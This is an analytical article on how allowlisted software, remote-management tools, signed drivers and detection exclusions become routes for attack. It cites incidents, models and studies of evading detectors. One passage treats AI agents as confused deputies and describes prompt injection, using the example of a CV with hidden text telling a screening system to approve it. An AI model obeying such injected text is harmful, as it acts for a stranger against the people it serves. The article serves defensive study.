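# Over-whitelisting: how trusted software and automation become routes for attack

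## What does an allowlist trust?

An allowlist is a list of the programs, accounts, web addresses or commands that may run or act on a computer system. The system refuses everything else or sends it to a person for approval. A denylist lists what the system refuses or sends to a person, and everything else goes through. Older documents call the two a whitelist and a blacklist, hence the term "over-whitelisting", which means granting a listed item more actions, reach, time or freedom from inspection than its task needs. Attackers who cannot get their own code past an allowlist look for a listed item they can act through, and an over-generous entry lets them do more.

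Email filters and firewalls also use allowlists, but the fullest guidance is about allowlists of programs. Under application control, the operating system runs only the programs on such a list. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with antivirus software, which blocks activity known to be bad and permits the rest. Antivirus software struggles with malware that nobody has seen before, and attackers increasingly tailor malware to a single target. Application control blocks such malware because nobody has approved it. The guide's simplest example is a public kiosk that may run only a web browser and its security software. Some products also keep a "graylist" of items that nobody has judged yet, and ask the user or an administrator to decide.

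### Why refuse by default?

The case for refusing whatever is not listed is much older than these products. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes this principle, "fail-safe defaults", among its eight design principles for secure systems, and credits it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. The paper argues that a large system contains more objects than its designers will ever think through properly, so they will get some wrong. If they leave something people need off an allowlist, the system refuses it, somebody complains, and the error is found quickly. If they leave something dangerous off a denylist, the system lets it through, and in normal use nobody may notice.

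This argument applies to omissions from an allowlist, but much less to entries that are too broad. An overly broad entry causes no refusals or complaints, so it can go unnoticed just as a gap in a denylist can. Day-to-day pressure probably makes the problem worse, because widening a rule stops the complaints from users whose programs no longer start. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker Rules*, a manual for the application control built into Windows 8, tells administrators to expect more help desk calls from these users at first.

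Blocking by default may also cover less than an administrator expects. AppLocker sorts files into types, such as executable programs, scripts and installers. It lets every file of a type run until an administrator adds a rule for that type, and then blocks any that the rules don't allow. Rules for code libraries, the shared components that programs load as they run, are off unless an administrator turns them on.

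Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An allowlist entry has a similar problem, because even if the system consults the list each time a program starts, it relies on a judgement made when somebody wrote the entry.

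### How a rule recognises a program

An allowlist rule usually identifies a program by its location (its path), its publisher's signature or a hash of its contents.

A path rule allows any file in a given folder to run. Sedgewick and colleagues call the path "a very weak attribute" on its own, since a malicious file placed in the folder can run too. In effect, the rule trusts everyone who can write to the folder. If only administrators can, it works reasonably well. WDAC, AppLocker's successor, checks for this when a program starts, although an administrator can disable the check. Even so, Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* rates path rules below signature rules, because folder permissions can change after the rule is written. A rule based only on a file's name is weaker still, because anyone can give a malicious file a familiar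 name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers names unsuitable as a basis for application control.

A publisher rule relies on a digital signature. To sign a program, the publisher computes a short digest of it and encrypts the digest with a secret private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate, issued by an organisation that has verified the publisher's identity, ties that key to the publisher's name. According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a successful check establishes that the code came from the source that signed it and that nobody has modified it in transit.

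A code signature is useful, but it is little evidence that software is safe. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* states that its signature system "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". Under the criteria Microsoft proposed there, applicants for a certificate pledge not to distribute software that they know, or should know, to be harmful. The protection therefore depends on that promise and on having a name to hold responsible. But thieves can steal a signing key, and applicants can give a false name. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal service that used invented and impersonated identities to obtain genuine signing credentials. Microsoft revoked over a thousand of the service's certificates.

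Publisher rules also vary in breadth. In AppLocker, the narrowest allows one version of one file from one publisher, and the widest allows anything signed by any publisher. One of the optional default rules for installers let every user run any signed Windows Installer file. A rule that names only the publisher falls between these extremes. It allows the company's future products without further review, and administrators like it because updates keep working. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that it also allows old versions with known security flaws, because their signatures name the same publisher. The remedy is to add a product name and a minimum version number to the rule.

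The most exact method is the cryptographic hash, a value computed from a file's contents that in practice no other file shares. Moving or renaming the file does not change its hash, but every update does, so somebody must add the new value to keep the program working and delete the old one to stop the outdated version from running. A matching hash proves that this is the file somebody approved, but not that the approval was sound. Organisations often build their first list by scanning a computer, and Sedgewick and colleagues warn that scanning anything but a freshly installed machine may add malware to the list.

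Their guide recommends combining signatures with hashes where an organisation can manage the work. Many products reduce that work by letting administrators name "trusted updaters", such as the software that installs patches. The product then automatically adds any file that a trusted updater installs or changes to the allowlist. The list's reliability therefore depends on the updater and on whoever controls what it delivers.

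Rules based on path, signature or hash identify a file, but they don't control what the program does once it is running or whose instructions it follows. The clearest example is a script interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions from a text file. Some application control products can only permit or block the interpreter as a whole, so permitting it also permits scripts that nobody has reviewed. General-purpose tools pose the same problem, which is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises adding Microsoft's denylist of its own abusable programs to defend against "living off the land" attacks, which use legitimate tools already on the victim's system.

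Security engineers distinguish between trusted and trustworthy components. A component is trusted if its failure can break the system's security, and trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. An administrator can make a program trusted by adding it to a list, but this doesn't make it more trustworthy. A trusted process is therefore a program or automated account whose actions pass with few or no checks, whether or not it is trustworthy.

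### The confused deputy

A program with no malicious code can still do damage if it has authority and takes requests from people who lack it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the standard example, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

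Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own folder, so staff had given it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost.

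The faulty line of code is surprisingly hard to identify. The compiler could not reject all file names in other folders, because customers had good reasons to use them. A special check for the billing file would not have been enough either, since the folder held other sensitive files and would later hold more. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone granted the licence. Finding the error would have meant examining every case in which the compiler wrote a file.

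According to Hardy, the compiler was working with authority from two sources. It had the licence for writing the statistics and the customer's own permissions for writing the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one it was using. This is a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

The underlying arrangement is called ambient authority. A program with ambient authority only has to specify an object and an operation, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the program's identity, regardless of where the request came from. Most computers still work this way. On Windows and Unix, a program ordinarily runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, whatever the task.

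Least privilege would have limited the damage at Tymshare, but customers could still have misused the compiler's permission. The compiler needed to write only the statistics file but had permission to write to the whole folder. Permission for that file alone would have protected the billing records. A customer could still have overwritten the statistics file by giving its name to the compiler, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too.

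Tymshare first tried a new system function that let a program state which authority it was using. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only thing that needed protecting. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Hardy was not a neutral judge, because he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, but his diagnosis does not depend on the product.

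Confusion of this kind is a central problem for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell (a program that accepts typed commands), a browser or an email account. The model writes a request, and ordinary software executes it with whatever permissions the agent has been given. The agent also reads web pages, emails and documents written by strangers. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in this content for the agent to follow. The Record gives the example of a job applicant's CV with concealed text telling the screening system to approve it for interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends treating the problem as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler had separate jobs to which a programmer could attach separate authorities, but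 a language model takes in its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Researchers are training models to respect such a boundary and building detectors for injected text, but the NCSC thinks a complete fix may never arrive. It advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is too great.

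### Five questions about any rule

Five questions cover most of what an allowlist rule grants: who may act, what they may do, where they may reach, for how long, and whether anyone still checks. A rule is over-whitelisted if the answer to any of these goes beyond what the task needs. Path, signature and hash rules deal almost entirely with who may act. Tymshare's licence reached too far, because it covered a whole folder when the task needed only one file.

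A backup program is a good test case because it does need broad access. Suppose one copies an office's files to a storage server every night.

| Question | Over-whitelisted rule | Rule fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any program signed by the backup vendor | The current backup product, running under its own account |
| What may they do? | Read, change and delete any file | Read files and add new copies, with no power to alter or delete old ones |
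| Where may they reach? | Every machine in the office and any internet address | The machines due for backup and the one storage server |
| For how long? | Indefinitely, at any hour | During the nightly run, until the office replaces the product |
| Does anyone still check? | Security software skips the program and nobody reads its logs | Security software still inspects it, and unusual activity raises an alert |

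Restoring files requires permission to overwrite them, so the office would give that job to a separate account that stays disabled until somebody needs it.

The fitted rule still lets the program read nearly everything, because a backup with gaps is not much use. Least privilege can therefore still mean broad access. An attacker who took over the program could read the office's files during the nightly run and fill the storage server with worthless copies. The attacker could not use the program to send the files to an outside address or destroy earlier backups, so the office could still restore its data from those backups.

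## Why do attackers prefer a process that is already trusted?

A trusted process can give an attacker four advantages: it already holds authority, it gets less inspection, its activity looks like normal work, and it can reach every system that trusts the same component. The fullest official account of these advantages is the guidance on living off the land that the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) issued with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It draws on real intrusions and on the work of red teams, which attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

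An attacker who brings in a new program often still has to gain the permissions the attack needs. Software for managing computers remotely or installing patches already has high privileges because it needs them to work. According to CISA, such tools can run commands on every machine in a network, including the domain controllers, which are the servers that check who may log in.

Trusted processes also tend to get less inspection. Many organisations run endpoint detection software, which watches each machine for suspicious activity. CISA reports that vendors of this software may assume the operating system's own tools are safe, and that administrators who fear the software will block their work ask for settings that let those tools through. CISA's red teams often found that organisations had made overly broad exceptions for one remote administration tool because administrators used it regularly.

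Even someone who does look may notice little, because the intruder runs the same files as the administrators, with the same hashes and signatures. Vulnerability scanners and other automated accounts also perform so many privileged, odd-looking actions that an intruder's few can be hard to pick out.

A management tool usually reaches only one organisation's network. A software supplier can reach all its customers, so a compromised supplier may be more useful to an attacker than any one compromised customer.

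Few processes offer all four advantages. The fitted rule for the backup program, for example, left it with broad authority but limited reach.

### What trust is worth to an attacker

A simple model shows how these advantages trade off against the trouble of getting them. Let V be the value of the prize, d the chance that defenders detect the attack in time to stop it, and c the cost of getting into position, which the attacker pays either way. The attacker's expected gain is

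V(1 − d) − c

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100. If the attacker brings in an unknown program, defenders catch it nine times in ten (d = 0.9) and entry costs nothing (c = 0), so the expected gain is 10. If the attacker works through a trusted process, defenders catch the attack only one time in ten (d = 0.1). Getting control of that process costs 30 (c = 30), perhaps for a stolen password or a flaw in the program, so the expected gain is 60.

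Defenders can remove this advantage even if they still catch trusted activity less often than unknown programs. When they catch trusted activity with probability 0.6, the trusted route also yields 10, and at any higher probability it is the worse choice for the attacker.

With these costs and detection rates, the trusted route is better only for prizes above 37.5. For a prize of 20, it loses 12 on average, while the unknown program gains 2. At a cost of 30, the trusted route would suit patient attackers with valuable targets, but the cost may often be much lower. CISA lists savings on custom tools as one reason living off the land works so well. If the tools are already on the machine and add no cost, the trusted route stays ahead until defenders catch it nine times in ten.

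A trusted process that runs in many places is more valuable to attackers, because compromising it once can give them access to many victims. Having more victims also gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. If ten victims each have an independent 10% chance of noticing, there is a 65% chance that at least one does, and the first to notice can warn the others.

### Does the move to trusted tools show that allowlisting works?

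A supporter of allowlisting could reply that attackers turn to trusted tools because easier attacks have stopped working, which would make this abuse a sign that allowlisting works.

The model supports part of this. Suppose that before the allowlist, defenders caught unknown programs only 30% of the time. An attacker seeking a prize worth 100 would then expect to gain 70 with an unknown program and 60 through a trusted process, so they would choose the unknown program. The allowlist raises detection of unknown programs to 90%, which cuts the expected gain from using one to 10. But the attacker can switch to the trusted process, so their best expected gain falls only from 70 to 60.

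The defender may even do worse against this attacker. If the defender loses whatever the attacker wins, the expected loss rises from 70 to 90, because the attack through the trusted process succeeds more often. Against an attacker after a prize of 20, the expected loss falls from 14 to 2, because the trusted route isn't worth using. In this example, allowlisting stops most of the small-time attacks and diverts the serious ones. The example leaves out attackers who lack the skill to use the trusted route or who move on to an easier victim, and both would count in the allowlist's favour.

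People who study the abuse of trusted tools still recommend allowlists. CISA's guidance lists application allowlisting among its main measures, along with monitoring the built-in tools that attackers commonly abuse. In a separate red-team advisory, CISA prefers allowlists for network behaviour because denylists mostly produce "an unmanageable amount of noise". SecurityWeek's *Trust-Based Security Models Ineffective* (2015) reports a talk by two researchers at the security company Kaspersky, who argued that allowlisting relies on a reputable developer, apparently harmless behaviour and a large number of users, and that attackers had found ways round all three. They still recommended blocking by default, with controls tailored to each organisation, which Kaspersky sells.

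However, attackers' abuse of trusted tools is weak evidence that allowlisting caused the change, because they also use these tools where nobody restricts them. In many of CISA's tests, the organisation had no record of normal activity to compare against and let the built-in tools run, so the red teams had no allowlist to get around. They showed that an attacker could take over the whole network with little or no spending on tools. Showing that allowlisting had raised attackers' costs would require comparing similar organisations with and without it.

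Blocking unknown programs is worth doing, but how much it helps against a determined attacker depends largely on how often defenders catch the misuse of trusted programs.

### Why defenders leave trusted activity alone

Defenders have a good reason to inspect trusted activity less. Suppose a company's computers produce a million routine events a day, and its detection software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Checking those 1,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Busy, powerful programs such as backup and management tools probably cause a large share of the alarms, and a single exemption can silence hundreds.

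False alarms also make the real ones less believable. Axelsson (2000) considered a small installation that logs a million records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, with two intrusions among them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the system raises about 100 false alarms a day, so even if it catches both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At that lower rate, 58% of alarms would still be real even if the system missed 30% of intrusions, so improving detection helps much less than reducing false alarms.

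Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore such a system. Nobody had yet run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of industrial plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the rarity of real attacks is still a primary cause of alert fatigue.

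*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or between 2 and 13 a day. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business explanation. More accurate software wouldn't remove these alerts, because an administrator had done what the rule looks for. The easy solution is to add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts for a particular program, account or folder.

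Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied how long exclusions last, using nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the collection's only means of detecting a particular attack technique, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first. Adding an exclusion solves an immediate problem, but before removing it somebody has to find out why it was there and whether anything now depends on it.

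Many of the exclusions were also loose. Among those based on a file's path, 64.1% would cover an ordinary program with no special privileges if it had the right file name. Another 33% covered protected locations, where an attacker would first need higher privileges.

These figures come from a shared collection of rules, and a company that uses it may tighten the rules or add many more exclusions of its own. About 17% of the changes flagged as exclusions also turned out on inspection to be something else. Neither problem is large enough to explain why more than five exclusions were added for each one removed.

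### Attacks that imitate normal behaviour

Removing the exclusions would not be enough if an attack could look like the program's ordinary work. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this possibility on pH, a detector that monitors the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. It learns which short sequences of requests occur in normal use and treats unfamiliar ones as signs of an attack.

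Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, can take control of the program without making any unusual requests, and can roughly predict what the detector has learned, because the same software behaves much the same way on similar machines. They started with an existing attack on a file-transfer program, which pH detected, and looked for a version that would cause similar harm using only familiar sequences. With the help of a search program, they found one in a few hours.

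The detector did force Wagner and Soto to drop some steps in the original attack, because those steps never occurred in the program's normal use, and to do the damage another way. They advised designers to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. This should work best for a program with a narrow job. An administration tool has so many legitimate uses that even a precise record would probably still allow many actions an attacker could use, and omitting some of those uses from the record would bring back the false alarms.

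The experiment covered one attack, one program and one detector. Wagner and Soto checked their sequence against the detector's records but never ran it as a live attack. They said it was unclear how serious the threat would be in practice. Still, the experiment shows that a low alarm count is poor evidence that a trusted program is behaving properly, at least when the attacker has studied the detector.

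### Finding out who is exempt

Attackers may not need to study the system if they can find out by trial and error who gets lighter checks. Some of the clearest analysis of this problem comes from airport security. In the late 1990s the US introduced a system called CAPS, which scored passengers for risk and selected the highest scorers, plus a few others at random, for closer checks. Everyone else went through standard screening and was in effect the trusted group.

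Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pointed out that passengers can tell whether the system has picked them. A terrorist group can therefore send its members on harmless trips first, then choose someone the system keeps passing over to carry out the attack. The group can do this without knowing the scoring formula.

Their model assumes that an airport has enough staff to check 8% of passengers closely. It also assumes, arbitrarily, that a close check catches 75% of armed attackers and standard screening catches 25%. If the airport selects the 8% at random, it catches 29% of attackers (0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25%). Under CAPS, the airport selects 6% of passengers by score and 2% at random. An attacker who has tested the system endlessly knows that their score won't get them selected, so they face a close check only if they are in the random 2%, and the airport's success rate falls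 to 26%.

The loss is only three percentage points, and the same formula shows why profiling is tempting. If nobody tested the system, a profile that picked out half of all attackers would raise the success rate to 51%. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of settings to find out how much testing it takes to make the profile ineffective. They assumed that terrorists score higher than the public on average. The profile did worse than random selection once the attacker had passed through four times without being picked, and was useless after six. Making the profile more accurate barely changed these results.

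Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, thought Chakrabarti and Strauss's analysis was too pessimistic. It had assumed that the group has an unlimited supply of members, that the system scores each member independently, and that discouraging results never deter the group. In Martonosi and Barnett's example, a lone attacker will go ahead only with at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of picking the attacker for close checks, which catch 85% of attackers, while standard screening catches 20%. Without a trial run, the attacker goes ahead and succeeds 41% of the time. With a trial run, the attacker gives up if picked and otherwise succeeds 80% of the time, so the overall chance of success falls to 32%.

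In this example, testing helps the defender because the attacker has nobody else to send. If the attacker had a second, independently scored member to try, the chance of success would rise to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for larger groups, but their result depends on how many alternatives the attacker has and how easily failure discourages them.

The pessimistic assumptions are probably closer to the truth for software. An attacker can often get the same security product and test attacks on it in private, where a failed attempt alerts nobody. A typical computer also has many trusted programs to try.

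Both papers favour improving the check that everyone goes through. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising the success rate of standard screening from 25% to 40% lets random selection catch 42.8% of attackers. Using rough guesses for current performance, Martonosi and Barnett calculate that improving standard screening by five percentage points reduces an attacker's chances by the same amount. To match that, the profile would have to identify about 17 percentage points more of the attackers. Martonosi and Barnett warn that nobody knows the true values, and that some improvements may be much easier to make than others. The equivalent for an allowlist is to keep inspecting every program to some extent, including the listed ones.

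### When an exemption improves security

An exemption can still make everyone safer if it frees enough effort for other checks. In a 2011 RAND paper, *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette worked out when this happens for a programme that gives lighter airport screening to people who pass a background check.

They considered three ways to exploit the programme, and each has a counterpart in software. Attackers could join it themselves, as Fox Tempest's customers did when they obtained genuine signing credentials under false names. Attackers could also trick or coerce an honest member into carrying a weapon, which resembles the confused deputy problem. Or an honest member could turn to terrorism after passing the check, much as an approved program can become dangerous when someone compromises its supplier.

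The model keeps total screening effort constant, so any effort the airport saves on trusted travellers goes to screening the general public. Extra effort brings diminishing returns. If normal screening catches 80% of attackers, half the effort catches about 55% and double the effort catches 96%. Trusted travellers get at least 25% of normal screening, because an honest member may be carrying a weapon for someone else. The 25% figure is arbitrary. Attackers who fail the background check join the public line without penalty.

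Without the programme, 20 of every 100 attackers get through. The table shows how many get through if planners choose the best possible cut in screening for each situation. The ordinary background check rejects 70% of attackers and 20% of honest applicants, while the better one rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants.

| Share of travel by people who apply | Attackers who apply | Attackers who get through, ordinary check | Attackers who get through, better check |
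|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 5% | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The programme roughly halves the number of attackers who get through when participation is high and few applicants are attackers. Low participation frees too little effort to make much difference. When many attackers apply, the quality of the background check matters most.

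These are best cases, because real planners won't know how many attackers have applied. Suppose applicants make up half of travel, the airport uses the ordinary check, and planners make the maximum 75% cut. About 9 in 100 attackers get through if none of them apply, but the same equations give about 26 in 100 if all of them do, which is worse than having no programme. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend designs that beat normal screening whatever cut the planners choose, even if another design could do better under ideal conditions.

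The model leaves out attackers who switch to another route, such as a job at the airport, and assumes planners can adjust screening effort smoothly. The worse existing screening is, the more exploitation the programme can tolerate, because screening of the general public has more room to improve. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) gives two conditions for an overall improvement despite some successful attackers: the saved resources must go into screening everyone else, and participation must be high.

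In computer security, analysts' attention is usually the scarce resource. Suppose analysts at the company with 1,000 false alarms a day can investigate 100 of them, chosen at random. An attack that sets off one alarm then has about a 10% chance of being investigated. If the backup program causes 900 of the false alarms, exempting it lets the analysts investigate every alarm from other programs, but they no longer see any from attacks through the backup program. The exemption is an improvement as long as fewer than nine in ten attacks go through that program.

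That share will probably change, because attackers who discover the exemption will start to use it. The exemption is more likely to be worthwhile if the backup program is hard to take over and can do little harm, and if the analysts still check a sample of its activity. If the company uses the saved time to cut staff, it takes on the new weakness without improving its checks elsewhere.

An exemption also gets riskier as the original check goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues thought six months of trusted status would be enough to worry security planners if the cut in screening was large. They suggested repeating the background check once or twice a year, partly at random times so nobody could plan around it, but noted that two checks a year could double the cost per person and that more frequent checks might put honest travellers off joining. Rechecking software doesn't carry that second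 risk, but somebody still has to do the work, and most of the exclusions in SigmaHQ were still in force after three years.

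## How have attackers used software that was already allowed?

An allowlist controls which files may run, but many listed programs take instructions from elsewhere. An attacker who can supply those instructions can cause harm through a genuine program whose signature and hash match the rule, without getting a new program past the list. MITRE's *System Binary Proxy Execution* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes one version, in which a signed or otherwise trusted program runs malicious content on the attacker's behalf.

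### Script interpreters and system utilities

Attackers most visibly abuse PowerShell, an interpreter that comes with Windows and that administrators use to automate their work. *Living off the Land*, published by CIS, a US non-profit that supports state and local governments, describes how ransomware groups have used it. REvil deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps of files, and Pysa stopped Microsoft's antivirus software and then deployed its ransomware. Administrators also delete old backups, stop services and install programs. A rule that allows PowerShell so that their scripts can run may also let an attacker's scripts run.

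Other utilities have narrower jobs but can still fetch files or run code on request. Windows has a background service that transfers files for other programs. A firewall that blocks an unknown program may let this service through, so the unknown program can ask the service to do the transfer. This is a confused deputy problem, because the firewall rule depends on which program makes the connection, not on which program requested it. Another utility registers code libraries with Windows and can run code while doing so. According to CIS, security tools may not monitor it, either because it is on an allowlist or because Windows uses it so often that most alerts would be false alarms.

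PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers, works only with an administrator's credentials. An attacker who uses it therefore abuses trust in a stolen account as well as in the tool. Several ransomware groups have used it to spread through a network.

Attackers sometimes install an interpreter themselves. Microsoft (2026) described intruders who posed as IT support staff on Microsoft Teams and persuaded employees to grant them a remote session. The intruders then installed a portable copy of Node.js, a genuine program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a malicious script. An allowlist that left out Node.js should stop this, but the list on a software developer's computer probably includes it.

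### From conference talks to state-backed intrusions

Security advisers were already promoting allowlists as a way to contain advanced attackers when researchers began to collect ways around them. In 2013, Christopher Campbell and Matthew Graeber gave a conference talk, "Living Off the Land", about what an intruder could do on Windows with the tools already there. In *Simple Windows Application Whitelisting Evasion*, Smith (2015) applied the idea to application control and tried to bypass it using only files that were already on the computer and might already be trusted.

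Smith looked for "sponsors", meaning trusted programs that run another file, and found at least four. He argued that developers think about what a program is for, while attackers think about what it can be made to do. The application control products also had a weakness. They checked files that Windows opened for execution, but Windows first opened one common type of program file only for reading and ran it later, so the products never checked it. This gap violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Smith predicted that attackers who met an allowlist would turn to living off the land.

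Public catalogues now list the programs that attackers can abuse. LOLBAS covers Windows, GTFOBins covers Linux, and LOLRMM covers remote-management tools. The catalogues save attackers some research, but the techniques were already circulating, and defenders can use the lists to decide what to block or monitor. Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, who studied Windows malware in *Survivalism* (2021), added two utilities to LOLBAS.

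State-backed groups adopted the approach too. Barr-Smith and colleagues name a tool used by the Russian group APT29 as one of the first detected cases. The best-known recent example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that CISA and Microsoft publicly described in May 2023. According to MITRE, it has used the operating system's own tools to keep and extend its access to victims' networks. CISA's 2024 joint guide reports that both Chinese and Russian state-backed groups have used such methods to keep long-term access to critical infrastructure. It is important to these groups to stay hidden for a long time, and a custom program on the victim's machine would give defenders something to find.

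### Signed drivers with known flaws

A driver is software that lets the operating system work with a piece of hardware. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they have more power than ordinary programs, so Windows checks their signatures. Attackers who can't get their own driver signed can install a reputable manufacturer's old driver, which is signed but has a known flaw, and use the flaw to act with the driver's authority. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver".

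Unlike the built-in utilities, the driver usually isn't already on the victim's computer. The attacker relies on Windows trusting the manufacturer's signature, which usually stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the driver.

Barr-Smith and colleagues called these attacks rarer than the abuse of system utilities. Their examples were the RobbinHood ransomware and several data-wiping attacks on Saudi Arabian systems. Ransomware groups have since made the method routine. Huntress (2026), a security company that monitors its customers' computers, linked four groups to more than half of the ransomware incidents it saw in 2025, and described a common set of tactics that includes using vulnerable drivers to block endpoint detection software. Ransomware is very damaging, but it made up only 5% of all the incidents Huntress saw that year.

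The fix is to block the flawed driver versions by hash or minimum version number, even though their signatures are valid. This can stop hardware from working for anyone who still needs the old driver, which gives administrators a reason to delay. Limiting who can install drivers also helps, although ransomware groups often have administrator rights by the time they need to install one.

### Remote-management tools

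IT departments and managed service providers, the outside IT companies that many small businesses hire, use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software to control computers from a distance. It can transfer files, run commands and restart itself after a reboot, functions that an attacker would otherwise have to build into malware. A rule that allows an RMM tool is based on trust in the product and may not restrict who uses it.

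Criminals have exploited allowed software for years. CISA (2023) described a widespread campaign from October 2022 in which phishing emails led people to download the legitimate tools ScreenConnect and AnyDesk. The criminals then used these tools in a refund scam to take money from victims' bank accounts. CISA warned that the criminals could also sell their access to other attackers.

A more elaborate version appeared in July 2026. *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of phishing emails that used meeting invitations, software updates and similar lures. The download was a genuine, signed installer for the remote-management product MSP360, given a misleading file name. It needed administrator rights, so the victim had to approve a Windows prompt. If the victim refused, the installation stopped and left nothing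 running, according to IntelFusions' *Phishing lures install two IT admin tools for backup access* (2026).

If the victim agreed, the attackers used MSP360 to start PowerShell, and PowerShell to install ScreenConnect. This gave them two ways into the computer, so removing one would not have shut them out. They brought in more programs through ScreenConnect, some named to look like parts of Windows, and then collected information and credentials. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Abuse MSP360 to Deploy ScreenConnect in Dual-RMM Phishing Attacks* (2026), Microsoft also saw attacks that month which began with a different management tool, Faronics Deploy, and has not linked the activity to any known group.

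Microsoft found no sign that the attackers had exploited a flaw in ScreenConnect, so a patch would not have stopped them. The victim's first mistake was trusting a file name. A rule that accepted any validly signed program would then have let MSP360 run, but a list limited to the remote-management tools the company used would have blocked it, unless MSP360 was one of them.

An attacker's copy of MSP360 is harder to spot at a company that already uses the product. Huntress' *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%* explains that an approved copy and an attacker's copy of the same product come from the same installer, sit in the same place and connect to the same supplier's servers. In one case, an employee fell for a ScreenConnect lure in February, but the attacker did not sign in until July. During those five months, there was almost no suspicious behaviour to detect apart from the presence of an unapproved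 program. The attacker then used the employee's email account to send lures for another remote-access tool.

Attackers may also use a service provider's tools to attack its customers. In November 2026, Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays* reported that attackers were using cloud-hosted ScreenConnect control panels to install unauthorised copies of the software on computers that providers managed. Lojo (2026), in *Huntress Warns of ScreenConnect Attacks Across MSPs*, reports 288 affected computers. Patil and Jasmin (2026), in *SCKit abuses ScreenConnect to deploy remote access and target technician sessions*, report that the attackers also targeted technicians' sessions. If a customer had already approved ScreenConnect, a rule that allowed it by product name alone would not have blocked the unauthorised copies.

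### How common is it?

Barr-Smith and colleagues provide the best historical measurement of how often malware lives off the land. They gathered 31.8 million program files, most of them malicious, and obtained reports on how 16.0 million behaved in a test environment. They counted a file as living off the land if it ran at least one built-in utility or signed administration tool for a purpose such as running other code, changing settings or stopping security software. On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware did so, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across collections. In a much smaller collection of malware from advanced groups, many of them state-backed, the share was 26.26%.

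These are shares of malware files, so a file that infected one computer counts as much as one that infected thousands. The true shares are probably higher, because some malware stops working when it detects a test environment. The study also left out attackers who type commands themselves after breaking in, as some of the most skilled groups do.

Less than 2% of the recorded uses relied on a tool's unexpected side effects. In nearly all the others, the malware used the tool for its normal purpose. Smith's sponsors show that trusted programs can have surprising abilities, but most of this malware didn't rely on such abilities, so fixing the odd behaviour of a few utilities would have made little difference.

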